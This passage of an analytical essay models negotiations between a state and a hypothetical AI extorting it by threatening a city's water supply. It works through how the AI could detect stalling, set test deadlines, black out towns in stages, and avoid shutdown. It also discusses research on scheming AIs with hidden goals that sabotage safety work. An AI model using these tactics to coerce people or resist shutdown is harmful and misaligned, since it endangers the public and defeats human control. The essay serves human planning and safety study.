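After four requests, the AI with the worst outside option puts the odds that the state is stalling at five to one, but it is still right to keep talking. Worsening the AI's alternatives could therefore gain the state more time than inventing better excuses. Officials would not know the value of *W*, but the AI might accidentally reveal something about it. In 2 to 80 per cent of episodes in Liu's tests, depending on the model, agents revealed the worst terms their side would accept.

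The result also depends heavily on how much the AI would lose by staying. If the state is using the time to prepare a shutdown, *L* might be 20. The limit for an AI with an outside option of 0 is then 0.33, so it would refuse to wait at even odds. But if leaving would also lead to a shutdown, *W* is −20 and the limit is 1, so no amount of suspicion would make it leave. A surrounded gunman is in roughly this position. An AI with copies elsewhere would be in a much better position and therefore harder to stall.

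Stalling is harder to recognise when sincere governments are also slow. If a sincere government asks for more time with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, each request multiplies the odds that the government is stalling by only 1.125. The AI with an outside option of 0 then leaves after six requests instead of two.

Keeping one date helps even more. In the original example, a stalling state meets a date with probability 0.1 and a sincere one with probability 0.4, so an on-time delivery divides the odds of stalling by four. After five requests, one delivery would lower suspicion from 0.88 to 0.65. A clever AI would learn less from the delivery of something the state didn't need, because a stalling state would willingly hand that over.

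The calculation also treats every request as separate evidence. If the same slow ministry causes all five delays, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and 0.88 is too high. Language models may also not update as the calculation assumes. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models' estimates of their opponents changed by about the right amount early in a game but by too little later. An AI that updated half as much as it should, multiplying the odds by the square root of 1.5 after each request, would reach a suspicion of only 0.73 after five requests.

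### How the AI could test the state

Instead of just counting the state's excuses, the AI could set short deadlines, demand proof that the state was keeping its side of the bargain, or, like the captors at Beslan, hurt people when the state was slow.

A short deadline helps the AI detect stalling only if a sincere state could meet it. If the AI demands that a treaty be changed by noon, every government will ask for more time, and the AI will learn nothing from the request. It would learn more by demanding something that a sincere state could do quickly but a stalling state would be reluctant to do. Suppose engineers have started taking pumping stations offline, and the AI demands that they reconnect one within the hour. If a sincere state would ask for more time with probability 0.2 and a stalling one with probability 0.9, a single request would raise the AI's estimate of the probability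 that the state is stalling from 0.50 to 0.82.

Reconnecting the station would undo part of the countermeasure, so officials who were only stalling would find this test hard to pass. They could prepare by keeping one station that they could reconnect without seriously weakening the countermeasure. They could also refuse for a reason that would apply to a sincere government, such as staff safety, although a capable AI would expect them to try this.

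The AI could respond to delay by harming people in stages. If it blacked out a town for every missed deadline, a sincere government would have a strong reason to hurry, and a stalling one might decide that the time was no longer worth the damage. But the AI would also give officials a reason to act at once with whatever they had ready. The London gunmen gave officials the same reason when they killed a hostage.

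Deadlines may also change how an AI behaves. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a time limit. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline, largely because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, it would be risky to let an extorting AI see that it will have lost by a known time. Its demands also may not shrink with time, as a bank robber's do. Across the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

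Finally, the AI could refuse to discuss delays, much as Ukraine refused ceasefire talks in 2022. It would then have to carry out or drop its threat, and the state would have whatever time the AI took to decide.

### The price of being caught

If the AI caught the state stalling, it would immediately stop believing the state's sincere offers too, and the state would need the AI to believe those offers if its countermeasure didn't work. Suppose the engineers fail and, after five requests for more time, officials decide they want a real deal. The AI's suspicion is now 0.88, and in the example it would leave even with an outside option of −3. Officials can limit the damage by stalling with true statements and keeping their small promises, since the AI would then have caught them being slow but not lying.

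Stalling might also make it harder, in the longer term, to strike honest bargains with AI systems, which some researchers want to do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly has goals its developers did not intend, but has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. People could offer it a donation to a foundation that would promote its interests. In return, the AI would admit to having these goals, stop sabotaging safety research and reveal any security weaknesses it knew about. This would help people handle later, more dangerous systems.

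Redwood Research considers making credible promises the central difficulty. An AI would have to believe that the offer was not an elaborate lie, and it could not easily sue anyone, because it isn't a legal person. The proposal lists "humans being cunning and breaking promises" among the things that could damage people's credibility. Feigned bargaining with an extorting AI would be a prominent example, and accounts of it would probably appear in later systems' training data.

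If people lost credibility, they would have to offer more in these deals. Suppose an AI could get something worth 2 by refusing, and believes there is an 80 per cent chance that people will keep their promise. An offer worth 2.5 is then just enough, because 80 per cent of 2.5 is 2. If a famous deception cut the AI's confidence to 40 per cent, the offer would have to be worth 5. Redwood Research accepts that people could make up for doubts by offering more, but warns that an implausibly generous offer might look like a trick.

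These deals are particularly vulnerable to a reputation for stalling, because the AI would have to wait for payment. Most of the donation would probably stay in a protected account until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, which might be long after the world had adjusted to much more powerful systems. Until then, the AI would have only a promise from people it could not force to pay, which is also what a stalling state would offer an extorting AI. Redwood Research recommends paying at once where an AI can immediately show that its behaviour has improved, which would help to distinguish these deals from stalling.

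A reasonable reply is that an AI already committing extortion is a different case. People still accept promises from the police even though the police lie to gunmen in the minutes before an assault. Tricking an AI that threatens a city's water breaks no promise to an AI that came forward voluntarily. It could even make cooperation more attractive, because an AI choosing between cooperation and extortion would see that only cooperative systems get paid.

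This seems right, and few officials would let people die to protect the chance of a future bargain. But the line between the two cases is less clear, because the AIs in Redwood Research's proposal are not innocent either. Deals are most useful with a system that has been sabotaging its developers' work. Such a system might wonder whether people would group it with the extorter and feel free to lie to it too.

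To make the line clearer, governments and AI companies could announce before a crisis that they may deceive any system that is threatening people, but will keep every agreement made through a separate foundation. Redwood Research already wants a foundation, so that an AI would not have to rely mainly on the company that built it. The distinction would hold only if crisis negotiators never used the foundation's name to gain time, even when an AI demanded the foundation's guarantee.
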